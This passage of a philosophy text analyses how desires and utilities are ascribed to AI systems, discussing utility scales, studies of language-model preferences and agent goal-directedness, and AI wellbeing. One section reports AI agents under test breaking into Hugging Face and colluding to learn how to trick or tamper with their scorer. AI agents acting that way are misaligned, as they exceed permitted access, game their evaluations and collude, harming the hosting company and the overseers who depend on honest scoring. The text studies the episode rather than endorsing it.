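Suppose one observer says that a loss, a draw and a win have utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for a chess program. (A utility is a number for how much the program wants an outcome.) Another observer gives them utilities of 3, 13 and 23. To find the value of a gamble, we multiply each utility by its probability and add the results:

| Option | First scale | Second scale |
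|---|---|---|
| Certain draw | 5 | 13 |
| 60% chance of a win, 40% of a loss | 6 | 15 |
| 40% chance of a win, 60% of a loss | 4 | 11 |

The order is the same on both scales, and it would be the same for any other gambles. Each utility on the second scale is twice the one on the first, plus 3. The probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, so the value of the gamble changes in the same way. With u and v as the first observer's utilities for two outcomes:

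p(2u + 3) + (1 − p)(2v + 3) = 2(pu + (1 − p)v) + 3

Doubling two numbers and adding 3 to each never changes which is larger. The observers therefore ascribe the same preferences to the program, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can represent the same temperature. "It values a win twice as much as a draw" is true on the first scale but false on the second, so it does not describe the program. "For this program, a draw is halfway between a loss and a win" is true on both. Utilities of 0, 8 and 10 would describe a different program, one that preferred a guaranteed draw to a 60 per cent chance of winning.

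Jeffrey's theory leaves even more open, because probabilities and desirabilities can change together. "White wins" had a desirability of 4 and a probability of 0.2, and its negation had −1 and 0.8. The probability-weighted average of the desirabilities is 0, and it stays 0 if we change the desirabilities to 2 and −4/3 and the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. On the new description, the player thinks a win more likely but values it less. Within limits, we can adjust the numbers for every other sentence to match, so both descriptions can fit all the player's preferences. Davidson finds this freedom appropriate, because an interpreter can also assign different meanings to a speaker's words and compensate by attributing different beliefs to the speaker.

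### Measuring what language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 23 language models by asking them to choose between sentences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options reversed, combined the answers, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

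Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The researchers conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some that are disturbing. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That result does not depend on the choice of scale, because outcomes with equal utilities on one scale have equal utilities on any rescaled version.

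Consistency is weaker evidence of desire than the conclusion suggests. A model that correctly answered which of two cities is larger would also produce few cycles, but it would be ranking cities by size, not by how much it wanted them. The fitted utilities show that one ranking accounts for most of a model's answers. Whether that ranking reflects desire depends on what else the model does, and the main experiments recorded only what models said they preferred. The question about paintings is also hypothetical.

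Davidson's complaint about experiments on people also applies here. A model cannot keep a parrot, so if it chooses "You receive a pet parrot", it might be answering as a person would, with "you" standing for an imagined owner. To decide, we would have to interpret the sentence and the preference together, whereas fitting the utilities assumes that the sentence has its ordinary English meaning.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They point out that behaviour alone can mislead. A system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or behave well only because doing so serves some other goal. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to move one step at a time through a grid of walls and open squares to a target square. It was given the whole grid as text.

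When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the target. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. That explanation fits two ascriptions. The agent might want keys as well as the target square, or it might want only the target square and expect the key to help. Ramsey and Davidson tried to resolve this trade-off between desire and belief, but these runs do not show which ascription is correct.

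Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the agent's internal activity, to see what the agent took the grid to be like. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Such moves may show a false belief about the grid rather than a weak desire to reach the target. But some of the agreement may be chance, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the target. The researchers also altered the activity of one layer of the network at the positions where the probe had read the map. This did not change the agent's moves, so the map may not have guided them.

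After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe became better at predicting the next step. If the truth of "It wants to reach the target" required a readable record of the target at every moment, the sentence would be less well supported just before the agent acted. If the agent's pattern of moves across many grids makes the sentence true, the drop in accuracy does not matter.

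### What seemed to motivate an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes a goal in its report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answer keys. The scorer was the program meant to mark the agents' work.

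The grammatical subject is "the attack", but attacks don't have goals, so the claim must be about the agents. It is roughly that they attacked mainly because they wanted to understand how the scorer worked. This does not imply that each of the about 700 agents who took part had this aim. METR elsewhere explains that agents joined because they believed the group's research on cheating would be useful, and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Both explanations can be true, just as a search party can have the purpose of finding a lost child when some members came to help their friends.

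"Primarily" could mean that one desire was stronger than the others in each agent, or that more agents had it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, supports the second reading, which requires no scale for the strength of desires. The most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared infrastructure.

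"Understanding the implementation of the scorer" has no subject and does not imply that any agent came to understand it. On the extended form of Davidson's analysis, the claim becomes "The agents wanted that. They understand how the scorer works." On Hofweber's analysis, the phrase specifies their aim without referring to an object called a motive. The phrase also gives only one step in a plan. METR later describes the aim as learning how to trick the scorer, and contrasts this with finding legitimate solutions, not with stealing answer keys. The agents may have wanted to understand the scorer only as a means to a passing mark.

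The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had completed their tasks in the intended way, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built this check. "The agents wanted to fool the check on their methods" can still be true, like the sentence about the missing proof. If it is, "There was something the agents wanted to fool" is true on the internal reading but false on the external reading, with real checks as the domain.

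METR had reason to hedge with "seemed", since it analysed its data by relying heavily on AI agents that it says are often unreliable. The claim is still informative to readers who doubt that the agents had real desires, because agents that wanted answer keys would tend to stop once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scorer would keep looking for information about it.

### Whether a system with desires can fare well or badly

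If AI agents do have desires, it may matter morally whether they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give an argument of this kind about language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores memories and plans:

1. A being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires.
2. Some language agents have desires.
3. So things can go well or badly for some language agents.

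The first premise is one popular theory of wellbeing. Goldstein and Levinstein also connect desires with the capacity to be harmed, but add that this capacity may require more, such as consciousness.

To support the second premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use agents that other researchers had placed in a simulated town. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like and changed its plans to suit them. On theories that explain desire by dispositions to act, or by how well a desire explains behaviour, this agent wanted a party. Fodor's theory gives the same result because the agent's memory contained English sentences about what it wanted, and these sentences influenced what it did.

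On one theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent that cannot feel anything has no desires. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction affects wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chooses the action by reasoning from its basic goals. This criterion separates planning from compulsion, but a critic can object that an agent might reason from a goal that does not appeal to it.

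Neither analysis of attitude sentences shows whether the second premise is true. Davidson analyzes a desire sentence with a that-clause as "The agent desires that. There is a party." This is true if the agent has a desire that matches the utterance, but the analysis does not say what having such a desire requires. On Hofweber's analysis, "that there is a party" specifies what the agent desires, if it desires anything. Davidson's theory of thought gives more reason to doubt the premise than his analysis of sentences does, because a stored line such as "You desire a party" might represent an end that the agent does not have.

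The first premise generalises over what a being desires, and Hofweber can state it without objects of desire:

⋀p ((x desires that p ∧ p) → it is good for x that p)

If wellbeing depends on how many of its desires an agent satisfies, we have to decide whether wanting a party and wanting guests at the party are one desire or two. If it depends on the strength of those desires, we cannot conclude from a utility of 23 for one agent and 10 for another that the first has more to gain, since the scales may differ. Davidson thought that we have some basis for comparing people, because we can make sense of another person's desires only by relating them to our own values. This basis is harder to rely on for an agent whose desires we know mainly from a few stored sentences.

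The form of the goal sentence also affects when a desire counts as satisfied. If the agent wanted to plan a party, its desire was satisfied once the plan was complete. If it wanted there to be a party, its desire was not satisfied until the guests arrived. If it wanted to give the party itself, a party that another resident gave would not have satisfied its desire.
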